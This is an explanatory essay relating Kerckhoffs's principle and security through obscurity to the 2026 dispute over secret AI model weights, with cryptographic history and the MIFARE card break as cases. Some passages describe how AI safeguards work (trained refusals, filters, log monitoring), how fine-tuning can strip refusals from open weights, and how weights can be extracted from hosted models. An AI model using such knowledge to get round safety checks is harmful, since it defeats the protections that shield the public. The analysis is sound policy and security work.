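# Kerckhoffs's Principle, Security Through Obscurity and the Withholding of Model Weights

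## Model weights, secret keys and Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule of cryptography, the craft of writing messages that an interceptor cannot read. It holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that the users share and can replace. Auguste Kerckhoffs first stated the rule in *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in a French military journal. Cryptographers have taught it ever since, and they use "security through obscurity" disparagingly for the opposite practice of relying mainly on attackers' ignorance of how a system works or of its flaws.

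In 2026 Kerckhoffs's principle became part of an argument about artificial intelligence. A trained AI model consists of code and weights, the learned numbers that the code uses. Some developers publish their weights and others keep them secret. In July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released Kimi K3, which approached the best American models in ability and whose weights anyone can download. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the shock prompted Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter against restricting such releases. Anthropic keeps its weights secret. Its head, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had never sought a ban and wanted safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, whether or not their weights are public.

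Some advocates of open weights argue that a company that hides its weights is relying on security through obscurity, which cryptographers rejected. Others reply that withholding weights is ordinary access control, which means deciding who may hold or use something and enforcing that decision, as people do when they guard a private key. Both sides appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, so their dispute depends largely on what the principle requires and why cryptographers adopted it.

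### Weights, and who can get at them

A large language model produces text by converting the user's words into numbers, combining them with other numbers called weights in a long, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and calculating a probability for each possible next word. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the model over a huge amount of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody chooses the final values or can read a model's abilities from them the way a programmer reads code. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, and the blogger Deepak Gupta, in *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter*, called it the largest open-weight model anyone had released. At one byte per weight, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

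An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually post the weights on Hugging Face, a central repository that hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The term does not cover the training data or training code, which many of these developers keep private. Anyone who downloads the weights needs suitable hardware but no account or permission, and the developer cannot see what they do with the model.

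The weights of a closed model stay on machines the developer controls. The customer sends text over the internet and gets text back. This lets the developer record use, refuse a customer, change the model quickly or withdraw it. Customers see only the model's responses, but they can learn a lot from them, and some use them to train their own models, which is called distillation.

People who hold the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights and so its behaviour. For example, a hospital might train a general model on clinical notes until it writes in the same form. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run it themselves and can reject a customer's training data. With an open-weight model, whoever has the weights decides what data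 to train it on.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, typically by fine-tuning the model on examples of refusals or by rewarding it for declining such requests. They place others on the servers that run the model. A filter, often a smaller AI model, reads the incoming request or the outgoing answer and blocks what it classes as dangerous. Monitoring software and staff also search the logs for patterns that can't be seen in any single message, such as a customer who asks for a forbidden procedure in twenty harmless-looking pieces. The company can then ban the account.

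A closed model can have all of these protections. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained refusals in the file, but can retrain them and alone decides whether to run a filter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which favours release, concedes that the original developer has no control over weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

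### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one, the cryptogram, and back again. The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the paper of 1949 that put the subject on a mathematical footing, defined such a system as a family of reversible transformations. If M is the message and E the cryptogram, then

E = T_i M,

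where the index i is the key. The cipher is the whole family T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on, and the key picks out the member that the correspondents will use today. The receiver, who knows i, applies the inverse transformation and recovers M.

The oldest example is the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a key of 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. There are only 26 possible keys, one of which leaves the message unchanged, so an interceptor who knows the method can try them all by hand. A simple substitution cipher, in which any letter may stand for any other, has 26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1 keys, or around 4 × 10^26, which is far too many to try by hand.

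The cipher is still weak. The most common letter in the cryptogram probably stands for E, and pairs of letters give clues to each other's identity, so the solver never has to search through the keys. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English normally leave only one plausible solution. A large number of keys is therefore necessary for security but far from sufficient, because the method must also deny the attacker any shortcut.

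Shannon considered the limiting case of a system with only one transformation, and so no key to vary it. By his definition, this system has no secrecy, because an enemy who knows it has the same information as the intended receiver. A cipher protects a message only because the correspondents might have chosen other keys.

### What Kerckhoffs asked for in 1883

Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. His subject was the telegraph-age army, in which many commanders had to exchange secret orders over long distances for years on end. He separated this problem from that of a few people who want to swap private letters for a while. Almost any ingenious trick will serve the letter-writers. Army commanders cannot change their arrangements whenever they like, and they should never carry an object or paper that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch. For them he laid down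 six requirements, in brief:

1. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not depend on secrecy.
3. Correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

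The second requirement is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The system must not require secrecy ("Il faut qu'il n'exige pas le secret"), and it must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble ("et qu'il puisse sans inconvénient tomber entre les mains de l'ennemi").

Two pages later, Kerckhoffs explained that by "secret" he meant the material part of the system, that is, the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices that an army needs to apply it. He expressly excluded the key, so the principle allows the key to be secret. He objected to secret methods because too many people would have to hold them. Every officer with a copy can lose it, and each engagement in which one of them takes part may expose the whole army's correspondence. An army that relies on such a method has to restrict it to the commanders-in-chief, which defeats the purpose. On this ground alone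 Kerckhoffs condemned the code dictionary that the French army was then using. He also rejected the rotating grille of the Austrian colonel Fleissner, which he thought close to undecipherable, because it could not work without secrecy.

Some officers opposed Kerckhoffs, arguing that orders in the field matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, and that frequent changes of key would make up for any weakness. Kerckhoffs answered that a besieged town's message to its relief force stays valuable for much longer, and that an enemy who has worked out one key can read every later dispatch in that key at once. He is the person most often quoted for the view that keys are safe because they can be replaced, but he was rather doubtful that people would replace them promptly. He thought the ability to change keys was essential but called it a deceptive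 advantage that nobody should count on through the accidents of a long campaign.

*(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, an introduction by the security engineers Alex Gantmann and Devdatta Akhawe to a reprint of the article, describes how Kerckhoffs's six requirements have aged. In 1883 everyone accepted the last three and argued about the first three. The first three still hold, but computers have made the last three largely irrelevant. Gantmann and Akhawe also think that readers remember the second requirement but forget the clause in the third about changing the key. The second requirement depends on that clause, because a system can safely fall into enemy hands only if its users can change the key afterwards.

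### The enemy knows the system

Shannon made the rule a mathematical assumption. To make the problem tractable, he wrote, "we shall assume that the enemy knows the system being used". The system here means the whole family of transformations and the probability of each key. Later writers shortened the assumption to "the enemy knows the system" and called it Shannon's maxim. Under it, the enemy lacks only the receiver's knowledge of which key is in use.

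He expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and he gave two answers. First, assuming that the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and it is realistic in the long run because designers should expect the system to be discovered eventually. Second, uncertainty about the system can be treated mathematically as uncertainty about the key. If an interceptor cannot tell whether a message is in a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher (a Caesar cipher whose shift changes from letter to letter), one can treat all three as a single larger system in which the first part of the key specifies which type the sender chose.

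This second answer also shows that an interceptor's ignorance of the type usually adds little security. If the three types are equally likely and have equally many keys, the interceptor has three times as many possibilities to consider, whereas adding two bits to the key would multiply them by four. Hiding the choice among three known designs therefore adds less than two bits of security, and every user loses that benefit as soon as someone identifies the design.

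Modern cryptographers state the requirement in terms of an attacker's advantage. Picture a game in which the attacker knows every algorithm in full, and in which the defender draws a key k at random and keeps only that hidden. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them, and has to say which it was. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The attacker's advantage is the amount by which they do better than that:

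advantage = | P(correct guess) − 1/2 |.

A cipher is secure in this sense if no attacker with realistic computing power gains more than a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means that as the key gets longer, the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. Stronger versions of the game also let the attacker obtain encryptions of other messages. In every version the attacker knows the algorithms from the start, so the modern definition incorporates Kerckhoffs's second requirement.

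A good cipher leaves the attacker with no method much better than brute force, which means trying keys one after another. According to *Modern Cryptography*, an open textbook chapter from Oregon State University, modern designers aim to make breaking a cipher take close to as long as trying every key, and they choose a key length that makes this infeasible.

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tries them in random order will find the right one after 1.7 × 10^38 attempts on average. At a trillion guesses a second, that takes 1.7 × 10^26 seconds, or roughly 5 × 10^18 years, which is several hundred million times the age of the universe. An attacker who gives up after one year has had about one chance in 10^19 of success. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, with a barely noticeable effect on the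 legitimate user.

That calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that brute force is the best attack, and the evidence for this has to come from people who have looked for shortcuts and failed to find any. The second is that the attacker has nothing except intercepted messages. The security engineer Jon Callas attached this condition to the claim that 128-bit systems are essentially unbreakable, in an email that appears in Coding Horror's *Brute Force Key Attacks Are for Dummies*. A thief who copies the key from a laptop doesn't need to guess it. A designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle relies on the secrecy of the key, which users still have to guard.

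### Why the secret should be a key

Any system that admits only some people must distinguish them from everyone else, and a cipher does this by what they know. Kerckhoffs's principle is that all of this secret knowledge should be in the key, because keys have properties that designs lack.

Shannon noted that a key should be as short as possible, because correspondents must deliver it by a route that the enemy cannot intercept and must sometimes memorise it. A 128-bit key takes up sixteen bytes, and a person can carry it on a chip or lock it in a safe. A design, by contrast, is recorded in manuals, known to engineers and built into every device that a customer can buy and take apart. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) argued in *Increased security through open source* that security should rely on user-specific keys alone, because many people share all the other information about a system and it will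 therefore become public.

A leaked key is also easier to replace than a leaked design. The key's owner can generate another at almost no cost, and users with different keys are unaffected. When a secret design leaks, everyone who relies on it loses protection at the same time, and the manufacturer has to invent a new design, test it and install it in every device in the field.

The last property of a key is that it is random, so the risk of someone guessing it can be calculated. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this argument in a 2008 reader comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a post on the blog of CERIAS, Purdue University's computer security centre. Felten wrote that one can work out precisely the odds that an adversary will guess a randomly chosen key, but has no hope of working out the odds that they will guess the algorithm. A designer who knows the odds can decide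 whether the rest of the system can tolerate the risk.

The figure of 5 × 10^18 years could be calculated only because each of the 2^128 keys was equally likely. Nobody can list all the ciphers that an engineer might have invented, or say how likely each one was, since engineers have habits, read the same textbooks and reuse earlier work. Under Felten's argument, a secret algorithm may be very hard to guess, but the defender cannot know whether it is. The argument also applies to keys that people choose badly. The odds of guessing a password built from a pet's name cannot be calculated either, and attackers exploit that.

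The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2002) argued in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* that if an algorithm, a protocol or an implementation has to stay secret for the system to be safe, it is part of the key and designers should treat it as such. By the standards above it is a poor key, because it is large, widely shared and hard to change. Schneier also concluded that secrets should be few. Where the loss of any one secret breaks a system, each additional secret is another way to fail, so a system with fewer secrets is more robust. Fabien Petitcolas (2023), in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, similarly says that designers should keep secrets to a minimum, and adds from Kerckhoffs's third requirement that they should make those secrets easy to replace.

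Schneier was careful about how far he extended this beyond ciphers. A cryptographer can use mathematics to reduce everything that must stay secret to one short key. Airport security has many potential secrets, including the design of the cockpit door, the criteria for searching passengers, the settings of the bomb detectors and the ways onto the tarmac. Different groups of people know each of these, and they can't be combined into a single key. Schneier concluded that airline security is inherently fragile, but he did not fault the airlines for keeping those details secret. He saw a continuum between the two cases. The positions of land mines, for example, are fully part of the key, while the army's method for choosing those positions has less need of secrecy, though keeping it secret could still add some security.

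### Security that survives publication

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should be secure even if its design is public. A designer can meet that condition and still keep the design secret, because the principle does not say that designs should be published.

Schneier treated publication as a separate decision and named two circumstances that make it worthwhile in cryptography. A large community is able and willing to examine a published cipher, so the designer gets expert criticism, and many others on the same side need ciphers and can learn from the result. Without these circumstances, publication may bring no benefit or do harm. His example was a missile's guidance algorithm. Few friendly outsiders could use it, but potential enemies could, so Schneier thought a government right to keep it classified even if the missile would work just as well with the algorithm published. He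 explained the US National Security Agency's secrecy during the Cold War in the same way. In his account, the agency did not need to hide its ciphers to keep them secure, but it did not want its opponents to learn from them.

Kerckhoffs went further than his own second requirement. He urged the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, that cadets could describe to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy. He wanted this not only for robustness but also because officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the blunders that give away the key of even a good cipher. This benefit of openness depends on people actually studying the subject.

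People also disagree about how much of a system the rule covers. Hoepman and Jacobs observed that in 1883 a system's design and its implementation were nearly the same thing, whereas today a short published protocol may run inside a million lines of code. They asked whether the principle also applies to the code, reported that academics disagreed, and argued firmly that it does. They granted that opening the source of an existing system helps attackers at first, because known bugs are easier to exploit, but held that faster repairs outweigh this over time. This last claim is a prediction about how programmers and attackers behave, and it does not follow from Kerckhoffs's rule, which concerns what a system depends on.

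### A secret cipher and a public one

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless smart card that many cities used for public transport, including London for its Oyster card, and many offices used for door access. Its maker, NXP Semiconductors (once part of Philips), protected it with its own cipher, CRYPTO1, and kept the design secret. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Flavio Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) cited company figures of about 200 million cards in use, some 85 per cent of the contactless market. The design stayed secret for 14 years, and the cipher existed only as circuitry on the chip, with no software version to analyse.

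Karsten Nohl, Evans and colleagues described in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* how they extracted the cipher from the chip. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, which took about half an hour, and polished the bare chip down layer by layer with very fine sandpaper. They photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope at 500 times magnification. The chip's several thousand logic gates came in only about 70 types, so the team wrote software that could find every gate of a type from one example. To locate the cipher, they looked for a 48-bit register, which a cipher with a 48-bit key has to contain, and found one in a corner of the chip. They traced the wiring around it and filled in the remaining details by watching a card and a reader communicate.

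Garcia and colleagues recovered the cipher by a different method. They used a home-made device, with around 40 euros of hardware, to imitate a card and send chosen values to a genuine reader. They inferred the cipher's structure bit by bit from how the reader's replies changed.

The design that came to light was poor. The card's random numbers, which were meant to stop an eavesdropper from replaying an old exchange, came from a 16-bit generator that ran through all its values in 0.6 seconds and restarted from the same point whenever the card powered up. An attacker who controlled the timing could get the same number every time. Garcia and colleagues found a further weakness in the cipher that let them recover a secret key from one or two attempted log-ins to a real reader, in under a second on ordinary hardware and without access to a genuine card. They carried out their attacks on the London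 and Dutch transport systems.

The case needs some care as evidence, because secrecy was not the only fault; the key was also too short. At the trillion guesses a second of the earlier example, trying all 2^48 keys would take less than five minutes, and Nohl and colleagues estimated under 50 minutes for an array of 64 programmable chips that they could buy. The same array would have broken even a flawless public cipher with a key of that length. Secrecy had prevented this attack for 14 years, because nobody can test a key without knowing the cipher. Nohl and colleagues therefore judged that the card's practical security had rested mainly on the belief that the cipher was secret. In Schneier's terms, CRYPTO1 had become part of the key, a part that every card shared and no owner could change.

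Cost was also a factor. The cryptographic circuit had about 400 gates, against 3,400 for the smallest version then known of the leading public cipher. The chip sold for half a euro, while tags with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice that. Buyers might have knowingly accepted the trade, but they couldn't judge it while the design was hidden, and the criticism came after people were already carrying the cards. Garcia and colleagues cited Kerckhoffs in concluding that the details of a system come out eventually, and that the earlier obscurity then leaves behind a system that fewer people have checked.

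That leading public cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), was instead chosen through an open process. In January 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, announced that it was seeking a new cipher for sensitive government information. NIST's *AES Development* records that the formal call that September required an unclassified, publicly disclosed algorithm, royalty-free worldwide, with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. In August 1998 NIST published all fifteen candidates, which came from twelve countries, and invited cryptographers worldwide to look for flaws. A year later it narrowed the field to five and invited further scrutiny.

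*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, by James Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), gives NIST's account of how it chose the cipher. The second round drew 136 sets of public comments on the five finalists, all of which NIST posted publicly. The selection team put security ahead of cost and flexibility. It considered a numerical scoring system but decided against it because too many of the criteria were matters of judgement. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in November 2001 it issued the cipher as a federal standard. By 2020 NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations. They all use the same published algorithm, and each user keeps only a key secret.

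## Which kinds of secrecy count as security through obscurity

People use the phrase "security through obscurity" for much more than secret ciphers. They apply it to software companies that hide bugs, householders who leave a key under the doormat, and sometimes anyone who keeps anything secret. In a thread on the mailing list of NANOG (2009), an association of network operators, Mike Lewinski counted a strong password as one layer of obscurity and concluded that most applications have little else to rely on. Stephen Sprunk replied that the phrase does not refer to keeping private keys secret, and the computer scientist Steve Bellovin agreed. All three would presumably have told a customer to pick a strong password and guard it, but they disagreed about the word "obscurity" because it can mean hiding any of several different things.

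### Designs, flaws, credentials and content

Suppose a hospital keeps patient records on a website for its staff. The hospital might hide how the site works, meaning the code that checks each login and decides which pages to show. It might also hide a flaw it knows about in that code, such as one that lets anyone see another patient's file by changing the patient number in the web address. Each doctor has a password, a credential they present to prove that they may enter. The records themselves are the valuable content that the logins protect.

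Critics of security through obscurity object to hiding a system's design and flaws. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines the practice as trying to maintain or increase security by keeping the design or construction of a security mechanism secret, and distinguishes this from concealing keys. The glossary extends the rule against relying on such secrecy beyond ciphers to software such as the code that checks a hospital's logins. If such code is well designed and written, an attacker who reads it should not find a way in.

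Hackers applied the phrase to flaws too. The Jargon File, their dictionary of slang, used it for operating system vendors that documented neither known security holes nor the underlying algorithms, trusting that nobody would find out or take advantage. A vendor could publish a sound algorithm without harm, but publishing an unrepaired hole would help intruders, so the vendor ought to repair it.

The classic statement of the rule against secret designs allows for secret credentials. It is the principle of open design, from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 list of design principles for computer security, which Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005) reprints. It says that protection should depend on the possession of "specific, more easily protected, keys or passwords" rather than on attackers' ignorance. Once designers have separated the mechanism from the key, many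 reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical customer can check it before trusting it.

More fundamentally, guarding content is normal because controlling access to information is part of what security means. In the glossary to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder defined security as the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it, and privacy as the ability of a person or organisation to decide whether, when and to whom to release information. By these definitions, the purpose of a hospital's security is to keep patients' records from strangers.

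The same object can fall under more than one heading. A software company may hide its source code so that competitors can't copy it, and that code may also contain a weak login check that works only while nobody has read it. The company is then guarding content from competitors and relying on a secret design to stop intruders. A credential can also become part of a design. MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists several programs that had a cryptographic key stored inside them. Every customer receives the key with the software, and anyone who takes the program apart can read it.

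### Relying on obscurity and adding it

Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue, wrote the CERIAS post to which Ed Felten added his comment about guessing keys. Spafford takes some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity", which he repeated in talks in 1990 and in *Practical Unix Security*, his 1991 book with Simson Garfinkel, though he did not invent it. By 2008 he thought most people who repeated the slogan had got it wrong.

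According to Spafford, a defender's main aim is to raise the attacker's work factor, the effort an attack takes, and a secondary aim is to improve the chance of noticing the attack. Secrecy can help with both, because an attacker who doesn't know how a system is laid out has to probe it first, and the probing may give them away. Garfinkel added in the comments that when code is hidden, a bug often lets an attacker only crash the program, whereas the same attacker with access to the code could take over the machine remotely.

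Spafford also argued that obscurity already protects most computers, since they run software full of flaws that nobody has found. This is true, but it supports secrecy less than it seems to, because nobody is keeping an undiscovered flaw secret. The software's owner can't hide it, repair it or warn anyone about it, and has just been lucky so far. The owner can decide whether to keep the flaw secret only after someone finds it, and Spafford firmly opposed trying to keep known flaws secret indefinitely.

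He objected that secrecy is brittle, because its protection disappears all at once when a secret design or flaw gets out. Worse, whoever discovers the secret may tell nobody and exploit it for months while the owner still feels safe. Spafford's remedy was to build systems with several layers of protection, so that a system would hold even if a flaw became public before it was repaired. He admitted that few consumer products were built that way. He thought companies could keep their secrets so long as secrecy was not their primary protection.

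MITRE draws the line in the same place, accepting obscurity as "one small part of defense in depth" but calling it a significant risk when it is the main protection. Errata Security's *Cliché* (2020), however, rejects the claim that obscurity is bad only when it is the sole protection, and treats that claim as a misconception that spread among people who learn security for certification tests. Shirey's definition also covers more than reliance, since someone who hides a design to *increase* security may have other protections. No authority can settle how people ought to use the phrase. For judging a particular system, though, it matters whether the owner relies on secrecy or only adds it to other protections, because that determines how much the owner could lose from a leak.

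Owners who rely on secrecy rarely admit it, and usually describe it as an extra layer. One can check by supposing that the secret is out and looking at what protection remains. A computer that accepts remote logins normally does so at port 22, one of some 65,000 numbered entrances. An administrator who moves the service to another port avoids automated attacks that try only port 22. An attacker who scans all the ports can find the service but still needs the login key, so the administrator loses only some relief from unwanted login attempts. The MIFARE Classic transport card also had two protections on paper, a secret cipher and a secret key, but it relied on obscurity because the key was too short to resist attack once the cipher was known.

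Many real systems lie between these two. Schneier ranked the facts about a company's network by how much they need to stay secret, with the exact settings of its firewalls first, their locations second, and the brands it bought last. Learning the brand saves an intruder a few hours of work, but an intruder who learns the settings may know which traffic the firewall lets through.

### The case against hiding flaws

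Hiding a flaw differs from hiding a sound design because the system's owner can repair a flaw. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that hiding flaws makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely. They wrote that some hackers gain status by sharing information, so knowledge of a flaw spreads quickly among people who might exploit it. Security professionals who stay silent keep that knowledge only from other defenders, who then cannot look for a remedy.

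Bellovin and Bush's extreme example was Bellovin's own paper, *Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins*. In it, Bellovin showed how an attacker could get into other people's machines by abusing the internet's directory, which translates computers' names into numerical addresses. The paper appeared at a conference in 1995, but Bell Labs' catalogue dates the work to 1991. Bellovin and Bush thought that keeping such information from the wider community had probably delayed the cryptographic protection of the directory, and that in such cases attackers can learn of a problem long before most defenders.

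The example is telling but limited. Not everyone was kept uninformed during the delay, since the paper's abstract mentions a defence that programmers at Berkeley had already put in place after hearing from its author. Bellovin and Bush also gave no figures on how often attackers find a hidden flaw before the manufacturer repairs it. Their text was a short Internet-Draft, a working document that engineers circulate for discussion, and it expired without becoming a standard. They accepted the custom of giving the manufacturer a short, reasonable warning before publishing a flaw, and thought it better still if programmers had time to test their repairs. Spafford, who blamed people who publish flaws and ready-made attacks to force repairs, could have accepted most of that. Both sides thought that a known flaw should stay secret only until someone has had time to fix it.

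Governments have made the same argument for secrecy about infrastructure. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of network failures secret because it feared they would show terrorists where the weak points were. Schneier (2004) granted in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that this might hinder less capable terrorists. But he thought that serious attackers would already know the weak points, and that telephone companies improve their service when customers can see how often it fails.

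In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) asked what AI developers could learn from these debates. They saw more value in secrecy than the slogan suggests, writing that the idea that hiding a system's workings helps to protect it is "in a technical sense correct". If engineers build in every known protection and then keep the design secret, attackers first have to figure out how the system works. Secrecy would make no difference to a perfectly secure system, but nobody knows how to build one.

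Hiding a system is useful only because it probably still has flaws, which is also why its designers need outsiders to examine it. Hall and colleagues gave two reasons for the security profession's low opinion of obscurity. First, depending on it is risky at best and at worst gives people a false sense of security. Second, in their reading of several decades of experience, closed systems tend to end up less robust. When researchers publish a flaw and how to mitigate it, the maker comes under pressure to repair it and other engineers learn what to avoid. A maker who hides the flaw loses these benefits without removing the vulnerability, which Hall and colleagues regard as the flaw itself, whether or not anyone has described an attack on it.

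Hall and colleagues drew this from the profession's accumulated practice, which had few written records and much of which they called folklore. Such evidence supports a general expectation about closed systems but cannot establish that a particular one is weak. They presented openness as a set of principles for deciding what to tell to whom, and did not ask anyone to publish every detail.

### Three questions to ask about a secret

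The disclosure test applies Kerckhoffs's principle to any system by checking whether its protection would still hold if everything except one named secret became public. Sprunk gave a version of this test on the NANOG list, writing that a system is secure if its owner can tell an attacker every detail except the private key and the attacker still can't get in. Bellovin added that someone from the US National Security Agency had once said the agency designed all its equipment on the assumption that the first unit off the line goes straight to the Kremlin.

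The test has a loophole because whoever applies it has to name the secret being withheld. If the maker of the MIFARE Classic could name the cipher as its secret, the card would pass, since the attacks began with working out the cipher. Sprunk closed the loophole by insisting that the secret be a key. Outside cryptography, it is often unclear what counts as a key, so two further questions are useful.

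One test of whether secrecy counts as security through obscurity is whether the owner can replace the secret after a leak, as people can with a key. Algorithms "make terrible secrets", in Schneier's phrase, partly because they are much harder to replace than keys.

The other is whether the secret is the protection or the thing protected. Miessler, in *dead drops and security through obscurity*, divides a good security system into a mechanism and a key, and says that security through obscurity is bad because it hides the mechanism. This division works well for locks and ciphers but leaves out the thing they protect. An owner who acts quickly can still prevent harm after a password leaks, whereas the leak of a patient's file is itself the harm. Hall and colleagues describe how organisations posted viewing histories, census records and student data online after removing the names, and how researchers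 then identified many of the people. The organisations became more careful afterwards but could not take the data back.

### Hard cases

The three questions often give different answers about the same secret.

| Secret | Does the protection hold if everything else is public? | Can the owner replace it after a leak? | Protection or thing protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random password | Yes | Yes, in a minute | Protection |
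| The hiding place of a house key | No | Yes, but the lock may need changing too | Protection |
| A web address ending in a serial number | No | Yes, but the new one is just as easy to guess | Protection |
| A web address with 120 random bits | Yes | Yes, but everyone who was using it needs the new one | Protection |
| The positions of land mines | Mostly | Only by laying the mines again | Protection |
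| A trade-secret recipe | Yes, if the locks are good | No | Thing protected |

A random password does best on every question, as long as it is stored separately from the system it opens. If the same password is written into every copy of a program, it fails the disclosure test, because publishing the program also reveals the password.

Zhen (2005), in *Insecurity through obscurity*, compared companies that hide their software's design to someone who hides a house key under a plant pot. The comparison is popular but not quite exact, because the householder is hiding a credential rather than the design of the lock, which any locksmith understands. The hidden key is insecure because there are so few places to put it near a front door, and a burglar who knows the habit can check the mat, the pot and half a dozen other spots in a couple of minutes. A choice among eight equally likely places gives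 three bits of entropy, compared with 128 for a good cryptographic key.

Miessler's own example, the dead drop, shows that a hiding place can be more secure than the householder's. Spies leave packages for each other at a spot that both know about and nobody else has reason to search. The method is well known from spy novels, so only the location is secret. The spies have a whole city to choose from and can pick a new place each time. Like the householder, they are hiding a location, but theirs is much harder to guess and they change it before repeated use gives it away.

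Unlisted web addresses are harder to classify. Many websites let anyone who has the right link open a private document without logging in, and password-reset emails work the same way. *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, Tennison's guide for the web's main standards body, treats this as a form of access control and explains how to do it properly. A stranger can find links that end in consecutive numbers by counting through them, but guessing a link that contains at least 120 random bits is as hopeless as guessing a good cryptographic key. Only the random link works as a key, though both may look equally obscure to the person who receives them.

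Although the random address may be a good key in principle, it is hard to keep secret because browsers and servers treat web addresses as public information. None of the three questions brings out this weakness. Browsers and servers store addresses in histories and logs, display them during presentations, and sometimes pass them on to other sites when a user clicks a link. Noah Mendelsohn, quoted in Rees (2014), objected to encouraging such links at all because the Web was not designed to keep addresses secret. Tennison acknowledged these dangers and recommended precautions, such as making a link expire quickly. Owners can also give each recipient a different link, so that they can cancel a leaked one without shutting out the other recipients.

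The disclosure test and the replacement question give different answers for land mines. Schneier counted the positions as part of the key. An army could publish its manual on laying minefields and still stop an enemy who lacked the map, although the manual would narrow down where to look. But if the map leaks, soldiers have to dig up the mines and lay them somewhere else, possibly under fire. The enemy also learns one position every time a mine explodes. The positions are a bad key by cryptographic standards, but the army keeps them secret because it has no better one.

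A trade-secret recipe shows why it matters what a secret is for. The company protects the recipe with a safe, a short list of employees and their contracts, and it could publish the model of the safe as long as it kept the combination secret. The recipe is as poor a secret as the MIFARE cipher if the only test is whether the owner could replace it, since the company can't make its rivals forget what they have read. But that is a reason to buy a better safe, and it would be a fault in the design only if the company relied on the recipe's secrecy to keep people out.

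The company's motive is commercial, and whether the public should accept the secrecy is a separate question. Businesses have long said that they would invest less in new products if they had to disclose how these work. Hall and colleagues reply that the security industry has become much more open and does not seem to have suffered for it. The answer also changes if the company hides the recipe because an ingredient is unsafe, since it is then concealing a flaw from the people it could hurt. A rival's chemist may also work out the recipe by buying and analysing the product, without opening the safe.

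## Whether weights are a key, a design or the thing being guarded

Secret model weights are harder to classify than a trade-secret recipe, which a company protects for its own sake. The weights resemble a key when a developer publishes nearly everything else about a model and withholds only them, as a cipher's users keep only the key secret. But they also resemble a design, because they determine what the model does, and they resemble the thing being guarded, because they are what a thief would come for. Kerckhoffs's principle applies differently in each case. Under the principle, a key can be secret, but a system's security should not depend on a secret design. The principle doesn't apply to the messages a cipher protects, which everyone expects to stay private.

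### Weights as a key

Cryptographers have made the best case for classifying weights as a key. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares a neural network with a cipher. A cipher is a function E_k that turns a message into a cryptogram, and a network is a function f_θ that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label. The key k and the weights θ each pick one function out of a family. Someone who sends chosen inputs to a hosted model and tries to work out θ from the answers is in much the same position as a codebreaker who can have chosen messages encrypted. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) takes the comparison literally and treats the weights as a secret key with 64 bits for each weight. On this view, a developer that publishes its architecture and withholds its weights is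 following Kerckhoffs's principle.

The notation is weak evidence that weights are a key, since one can write any function with adjustable settings as f_θ. On paper, Shannon made the choice between three types of cipher part of the key, but that didn't make the choice a good secret. The test is whether weights have the properties that make keys worth relying on. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, names two properties that a legitimate secret should generally have. Its owner must be able to generate a new one efficiently after a leak, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret.

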